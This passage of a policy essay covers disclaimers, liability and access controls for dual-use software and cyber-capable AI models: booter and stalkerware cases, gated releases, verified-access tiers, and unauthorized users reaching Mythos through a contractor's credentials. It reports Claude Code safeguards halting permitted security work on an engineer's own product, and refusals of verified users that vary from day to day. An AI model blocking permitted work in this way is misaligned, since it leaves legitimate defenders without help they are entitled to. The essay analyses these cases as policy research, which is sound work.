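Matthew Gatrel, who ran the booter DownThem, was tried by a jury. He formally prohibited customers from using the service illegally, but prosecutors showed that he had advised them on their attacks. He sometimes also attacked a prospective customer's intended target and sent a screenshot of the result to prove that the service worked. These demonstrations make the ban look like marketing rather than a real restriction. Customers launched or attempted more than 200,000 attacks. The jury convicted Gatrel of three felonies in 2021, and he received two years in prison.

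Sellers of stalking software face a greater legal risk, because federal law makes it a crime to knowingly sell a device whose design makes it primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications. In 2014 Hammad Akbar pleaded guilty to selling and advertising StealthGenie, an app that secretly monitored calls and messages on another person's phone. He paid a $500,000 fine. His company had predicted in its business plan that most sales would come from people who suspected their partners of cheating.

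The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has also acted against such apps without proving a crime. In 2019 it brought a case against Retina-X, which stated in its legal policies that its monitoring apps were for parents and employers. The FTC alleged that the company did nothing to ensure this and showed buyers how to hide the app on the phone. Under the settlement, Retina-X could sell such apps only if buyers stated a lawful purpose and the phone displayed an icon naming the app. Only a parent monitoring a child could remove the icon. The FTC evidently saw some value in a written promise, but it also required a design that would let the person being watched find out.

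| Seller | What the seller put in writing | Evidence that outweighed it |
|---|---|---|
| Huddleston, NanoCore | No illegal use | Features for secret spying, sales on a hacking forum, admitted knowledge of buyers' plans |
| Gatrel, DownThem | No illegal use | Advice on attacks, attacks carried out as demonstrations |
| Retina-X | For monitoring children and employees | No checks on buyers, instructions for hiding the app |

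Developers of ordinary security tools face less legal risk if they act consistently with their disclaimers. A developer who publishes a tool at a security conference, refuses to help people who describe an illegal plan, and never advertises to criminals would be difficult to prosecute with or without a disclaimer.

AI developers may also face prosecution. Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after reviewing the Florida State University gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, and the Florida Attorney General said in June 2026 that it was continuing. Intent would probably be much harder to prove than in Gatrel's case, because OpenAI's staff didn't know the gunman or choose to help him.

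### Whether shifting liability weakens safeguards

Developers write disclaimers partly to shift liability, and the disclaimers often protect them from claims by their own users. This protection could increase misuse if a company that expects to pay for less harm also spends less on preventing it.

Suppose a chatbot company could prevent 20 serious injuries a year with a safeguard that costs $2 million. Without the safeguard, a quarter of the victims would win $500,000 each, so the company would expect to pay $2.5 million and would save money by building it. But if 15 of the 20 victims are users whose claims the company's terms limit to $100, the expected payout falls to about $625,000, and the safeguard would cost the company more than it saves. The safeguard would prevent the same injuries in both cases, but the terms reduce how much of the harm the company has to pay for.

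If all 20 victims were outsiders, the terms would make no difference to this calculation. Disclaimers should therefore weaken safeguards most where a tool harms its user, as in the Raine case, and least where it harms outsiders. Fraud and hacking mostly harm outsiders, but the victims often don't know which tool the criminal used, so the maker may have little reason to fear a lawsuit even without a disclaimer.

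Liability can also discourage a company from looking for misuse. A provider that monitors its users may later have to explain why it didn't act on what it saw, while one that doesn't monitor them can more easily claim ignorance. This is an argument for holding providers responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew.

There seems to be no study of whether AI or software companies with stronger disclaimers build fewer safeguards. A simple comparison would be misleading, because a cautious company probably both writes stronger disclaimers and builds more safeguards. The closest evidence, from other products, is mixed. Polinsky and Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), found little evidence that lawsuits had made widely sold products safer, and argued that regulation and fear of bad publicity already give makers strong reasons to be careful.

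Shielding makers from liability can even make users more careful. Since 1994, American law has generally protected makers of small aircraft from lawsuits once a plane is 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that the planes had fewer accidents after passing that age, apparently because pilots and owners took more care. But pilots risk their own lives, whereas someone who misuses a voice-cloning program usually endangers somebody else. The study also can't show whether protection from lawsuits would change how makers design planes, because these planes had been built long before.

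The timing of OpenAI's first parental controls suggests that lawsuits can lead to safeguards. The Raines sued the company on August 26, 2025, and the Florida Attorney General dates the controls to September. But the suit also brought intense publicity, and OpenAI may already have been working on the controls, so the timing doesn't prove that fear of damages prompted them.

The EU directive gives researchers a better opportunity, because they could compare safeguards in commercial software before and after December 2026 with those in non-commercial open-source software, which stays exempt. The comparison would be imperfect. The EU's AI Act is introducing other duties over the same period, and a company that adds a safeguard for European customers will often add it for everyone.

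## Choosing restrictions for an AI model release

To choose restrictions that would prevent harm, a developer can name the harm, estimate who would cause it, find out what those people could use instead, and then choose a form of access. It makes sense to write the terms last, because the form of access determines which terms anyone can enforce. Fear of lawsuits may be a reason to restrict a model, but it doesn't help the developer tell which restrictions would prevent harm.

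Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. The model could help security teams repair their systems, but also help criminals break into them.

### Naming the harm

A specific definition of misuse, such as "breaking into the networks of small organizations without permission", helps the company decide which users to worry about and which incidents to count. "Misuse of our model" is too vague to guide the later choices. A narrow definition can leave out harm nobody expected, such as a stalker using the model to get into a former partner's phone. The company can reduce this risk by revising the definition when new kinds of incident appear.

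A restriction defined too broadly hurts honest users. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it (InternetUA, *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки*, 2026). A model that refuses every request to attack software will therefore refuse a good deal of defensive work.

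OpenAI defines cyber abuse mainly by intent and authorization. Its customers may not compromise a system maliciously, without permission, or beyond what the permission covers. These are the right criteria, but OpenAI usually can't tell from a request whether the system's owner has agreed, which is a good reason to check who is asking.

### Who causes the harm, and what else they could use

The company needs to know each group's share of the harm, but it will have to guess. Police reports and the accounts it banned from earlier models can help, though both leave out people who avoided detection. It should try a range of guesses and see whether any of them changes its decision.

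The company can check for substitutes by giving the same tasks to the best open-weight models. If they do nearly as well, a criminal loses little by being refused. This test is cheap, but it doesn't measure how many people would switch to a substitute, and some wavering users won't know how to run a model on their own computers. The results also go out of date, so the company should repeat the test every few months.

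Anthropic's justification for restricting its strongest models depends on whether similar models are available elsewhere. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this gave defenders time to fix weaknesses before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. On this view, the restriction was bound to lose much of its value as similar models spread, and it worked if defenders used the time well.

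### Application forms and click-through gates

Meta announced LLaMA, its first family of Llama language models, in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided on each application individually. The license allowed only noncommercial research. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then get them without asking Meta.

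Meta's form probably put off some people who were only curious, but it couldn't keep the model among approved researchers because, as with security software, one leaked copy was enough to spread it. We can learn little about harm from the leak, because nobody knows how many of the people who downloaded the model wanted to misuse it, or what they would have used otherwise. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to nearly anyone who accepted its license, including most businesses.

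Developers can put a similar gate in front of a model on Hugging Face. Visitors must log in and agree to share their username and email address, and the developer can add questions or a box to tick. The developer can review each request or let the site approve them all automatically, in which case the gate checks little more than whether the visitor has an account.

Even a weak gate has some uses. It puts a short warning where users will see it, gives the developer evidence that they accepted the license, and collects addresses for a later safety notice. Honest users lose a little privacy, and automated downloads become harder. But people can also get the model without going through the gate. Meta's license lets people share copies of Llama if they include the license, and other Hugging Face accounts offer copies without Meta's form. A developer could forbid sharing, but that would remove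 much of the benefit of an open release, and the LLaMA leak suggests that it wouldn't work for long.

### Who can use the strongest cyber models

OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest cyber models on machines they control, or through cloud partners, so approved customers don't receive the weights and can't leak them. Both companies check customers before reducing a model's refusals for them.

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the program would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued that it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that objective identity checks would be fairer than case-by-case judgment. The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, which gained two access tiers, Blue and Red, in August.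 Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organizations | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, testing repairs | For individuals, identity, a paid plan and a physical security key; for organizations, a separate review |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced security tests and research on weaknesses | A review of the organization, plus separate approval for the newest cyber model |
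| Anthropic Defense | Individuals and organizations | Much the same as Blue | Photo ID, business details for organizations, a description of the work |
| Anthropic Red Team | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing and building attack tools | Evidence of real testing work, tighter account security, background checks on staff |
| Anthropic Specialized | Organizations, up to 25 users | Testing systems such as power grids | An in-depth review with the US government |

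OpenAI's identity check for individuals includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires a hardware-backed passkey, which makes it harder for a thief to take over an approved account. Anthropic relies partly on applicants' word, because organizations attest to their own security measures.

Approval for a lower access tier may change very little. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often models carried out advanced requests, such as getting around a login. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the version for the lower tier, Blue, completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. The check for Red access therefore matters most for this kind of work. Blue may help much more with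 everyday defense, which the test didn't cover. But Blue users still get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, and individuals can't apply for Red.

Companies can also give customers the results of a model's work without letting them instruct it. Since August, Anthropic has let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs. Anthropic argues that this is much less risky than direct access because customers can't ask the model to write an attack. That seems right, and the service is also easier for a small team with no security specialist to use. Someone could still submit another organization's code to find its weaknesses, so the provider has to check whose code it is.

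### Outsiders who got in

A few people in a private online group started using Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used that person's credentials to get in, and that Anthropic saw no sign of activity beyond the contractor's systems. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, the group worked out where the model was partly from information in an earlier leak. The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks.

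About 40 companies had official access. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this probably gave thousands of people access and made a leak almost inevitable. If 5,000 people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach would be over 99%.

The breach was less serious than the LLaMA leak in one important way, because Anthropic could still cut the group off, while Meta couldn't recall the leaked files. But the group reportedly still had access when the story broke. A provider can revoke only the access it knows about, so it needs to monitor contractors and staff as well as check customers.

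OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A criminal who stole an approved account, or an approved tester who turned to crime, would not have to fool the identity check.

### What the checks cost defenders

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models have refused many defenders' requests at high rates. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product they were responsible for. Claude Code found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting days for approval, handing over a passport or other ID, and giving up any exemption from data retention.

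Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* that Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows security research on one's own systems, and that the engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. This is a single case, and the engineer didn't say which Claude model was involved. Anthropic says people don't need special approval for everyday tasks such as reviewing code and patching known flaws. But if the account is accurate, the safeguards blocked work that the policy was meant to allow.

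Delays in granting access matter most during an attack. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictions hamper teams responding to incidents while attackers face no such limits. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, but even that is too slow for a hospital whose computers are failing. Its target for the Red Team tier is two weeks, and high demand has made those reviews take longer. Organizations therefore need to apply before an emergency, which is easier for those that already employ a security team.

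Approval also doesn't guarantee consistent help. According to InternetUA, security professionals complain that even after verification, the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

Small companies have particular trouble proving what they do. A penetration-testing company can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Without either, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and evidence of recent client work. A skilled tester who has just started a one-person company could easily fail to meet these requirements. Companies also need separate approval to use the program for clients, which is most of what a small consultancy does.

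Some organizations may not qualify no matter how much evidence they have. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for refusal that included the legal environment where an organization operates and the risk that someone could force it to share access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI doesn't offer individual access in every region. These limits may be sensible, but they exclude honest defenders because of where they live.

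OpenAI's program also shut out people it had already approved. In August 2026, users reported in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, that they had lost access without warning. Some tried to verify again as instructed and failed, and at least one could no longer start the process after three attempts. OpenAI apologized for what it called its own error, but told affected users to reapply under current rules, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't override a verification decision. People with problems are more likely to post, so the discussion doesn't show how common this was. OpenAI's explanation also doesn't rule out that some of these users should have failed the original check.

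Subsidies help with another part of the cost. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, with priority for water systems, local governments, community banks and other organizations with limited resources. Anthropic set up a $35 million credit fund for open-source security work. A small water company may value the training more than the discount, because it may have no one who knows what to ask the model. Neither program helps an honest applicant who can't pass the checks.

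OpenAI said in September that it had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces, but it didn't say how many it had refused. The number of refusals matters because most applicants are probably honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 are criminals. A check that stops 90% of the criminals and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else will turn away 90 criminals and 495 defenders. That may be worthwhile if each criminal would have attacked dozens of hospitals, but not if the criminals can download something just as good.

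### Comparing three ways to release the model

The formula for net effect can combine these considerations. Suppose careless users would cause 20% of the harm from the company's new model, wavering users another 20%, and determined criminals 60%. As before, *e* stands for deterrence, which here includes people shut out, and *d* for displacement. The resulting percentages are reductions in total harm. All the inputs are invented.

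| Option | Careless | Wavering | Determined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with a notice | e = 0.4, d = 0: 8.0% | e = 0.25, d = 0.2: 4.0% | e = 0.02, d = 0.9: 0.1% | 12.1% |
| Hosted model with enforced rules | e = 0.6, d = 0: 12.0% | e = 0.6, d = 0.3: 8.4% | e = 0.4, d = 0.7: 7.2% | 27.6% |
| Verified access | e = 0.9, d = 0: 18.0% | e = 0.9, d = 0.4: 10.8% | e = 0.8, d = 0.7: 14.4% | 43.2% |
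| Verified access when an equal open model exists | e = 0.9, d = 0: 18.0% | e = 0.9, d = 0.4: 10.8% | e = 0.8, d = 0.95: 2.4% | 31.2% |

Verified access does best here, but these results depend on the assumptions. If an equivalent open model exists, the displacement of determined users rises from 0.7 to 0.95, and that change alone reduces the benefit of verified access by 12 percentage points. It would also reduce the benefit of the hosted service to 21.6%.

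The zeros for careless users are also doubtful. A good warning may teach someone to avoid a mistake with any model, but someone who fails an identity check learns nothing and may make the same mistake with another model. If half of the careless people shut out by verification did that, the figure in the last row would drop from 31.2% to 22.2%, which is barely better than the hosted service.

With these values of *e* and *d*, verified access prevents more harm than the hosted service in every group, and the hosted service prevents more than the notice, so changing the groups' shares of the harm would not change the order of the first three options. The formula tends to favor strict options because it leaves out everything honest users lose. The company has to weigh the extra reduction in harm against turning away defenders, and the reduction often won't justify that for an ordinary model or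 one with good open substitutes.

The company could also combine these options by offering a hosted version to everyone, reserving the riskiest abilities for verified customers, and selling a scanning product that returns only repairs. Anthropic does roughly this now. A university group that can't afford to run a hosted service may have to choose between releasing the model's weights openly and not releasing it at all.

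### When to release openly without use limits

The case for open release is strongest when similar models are already available. Criminals can then use those models without applying to anyone, so the checks burden only honest people. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, argues that refusals push law-abiding professionals toward Chinese open-weight models such as GLM. If so, American companies can no longer monitor those users and have prevented little harm.

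Some defenders need a private copy of the model even if a hosted service would approve them. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, told InternetUA that his company looks for vulnerabilities on local systems so that the material never leaves its control. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and criminals could exploit it before it is fixed. A local copy also keeps working when a provider changes its rules or its verification system makes a mistake.

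If the developer does release the weights, it can publish advice instead of use limits. The assumption in this example is that a clear notice prevents most of the misuse that text can prevent, so a binding clause would add little.

The argument that criminals have alternatives is weaker for the first open model with a dangerous ability. In the example, an equally capable open model cuts the benefit of verified access from 43% to 31%, and the developer who releases that model is responsible for the difference. Later releases of similar models reduce the benefit much less. An open release also can't be undone, whereas a company that starts with a hosted service can publish the weights later. Developers should therefore find out whether they would be first before they rely on this argument.

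### Writing terms that someone can act on

For each term, the company should know who would notice a breach and what they could do about it. On its hosted service, staff could notice that a customer is testing hundreds of unrelated websites, ask for proof of permission, and suspend the account. For a downloadable model, Hugging Face could remove a modified version advertised for writing malware, but nobody would see a criminal using it at home. The license could therefore forbid publishing such versions and present its other restrictions as advice.

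This test shouldn't be too strict. The US Department of Defense took two restrictions seriously even though Anthropic couldn't monitor how it used Claude, so a term may be worth keeping if identifiable customers would honor it. Monitoring also has drawbacks. Anthropic generally requires customers in its verified program to let it keep their data, but an organization that already has an exemption for Anthropic's most advanced models can avoid this. An engineer at a small company is less likely to have an exemption.

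When a model's weights are open, the people who build products on it are often best placed to reduce misuse, and they need facts about the model more than prohibitions. Chae and colleagues propose that developers publish a standard "safety card" along with a usage policy and a license that includes it. Of the 500 popular models they surveyed, 498 had a model card, but many cards contained only vague warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and no information about what the developer had tested.

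The proposed card would list the models whose output helped train the new one, describe its safety training, and report how it behaved in tests. A developer might write that the model refused 95% of direct requests for harmful instructions. The card would also report whether retraining can remove the safeguards, and state that the results apply only to that release. A company building a medical chatbot could use this information to decide which filters to add. A criminal could also use it to choose a model with weak safeguards, so developers should be careful about how much they explain.

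The survey may make existing cards look better than they are. Chae and colleagues counted keywords and found that 256 models had cards with at least one word from their category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. But that category includes every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's multilingual capabilities would count.

Chae and colleagues respond to the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone by saying that model cards are for technically skilled readers. This response is only partly convincing, because technical users ignored many browser warnings and most StarCoder applications dropped the model's license label. Developers might also write flattering cards. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and want websites to require people to acknowledge safety information before downloading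 a model. They say it is still unknown how the cards affect misuse, and propose comparing misuse across models with more and less complete documentation. A website could get a clearer answer by showing the new card to a random half of developers and checking which safeguards they add.

### Records that would let an outsider judge the result

Before the release, the company should decide what to record, because it can't reconstruct much of this information later. An independent researcher would need more than the number of users the company approved or banned.

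| What to record | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The exact text, settings and model version, with the date of every change | Whether misuse changed when a restriction did, or when something else did |
| How many people saw each warning, and how much they used the model | Whether misuse fell per user or the service simply shrank |
| Violations by type, with the detection method used | Whether a rise reflects more misuse or better detection |
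| A regular review of randomly chosen conversations | How much misuse the detector misses, and how often it blocks honest work |
| Warnings, bans, repeat violations and successful appeals | Whether a penalty changed what people did next |
| Applications, refusals, reasons and waiting times, by size and country of applicant | Who bears the cost of verification |
| Leaks, stolen accounts and misuse by approved users | How often the checks failed |
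| Repeated tests of the best open alternatives | Whether displacement has probably become easier |

A company that releases downloadable weights can keep only some of these records. It can log downloads from its own page, complaints, requests to remove modified versions, and how long websites took to respond. It should also regularly save a list of known copies and derivatives, because some will disappear.

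These records contain sensitive customer information, so the company should give outsiders totals where possible and let a small number of auditors check the underlying data under confidentiality rules. It should delete conversations once the auditors have finished with them, because security teams have good reason to worry about a permanent archive of their unfixed weaknesses.

The company can also give outsiders a fair comparison by showing a new warning to randomly chosen customers first, or by extending verified access to similar organizations at different times. It should write down beforehand which result would count as failure, such as no fall in repeat violations after six months, and publish the result either way.
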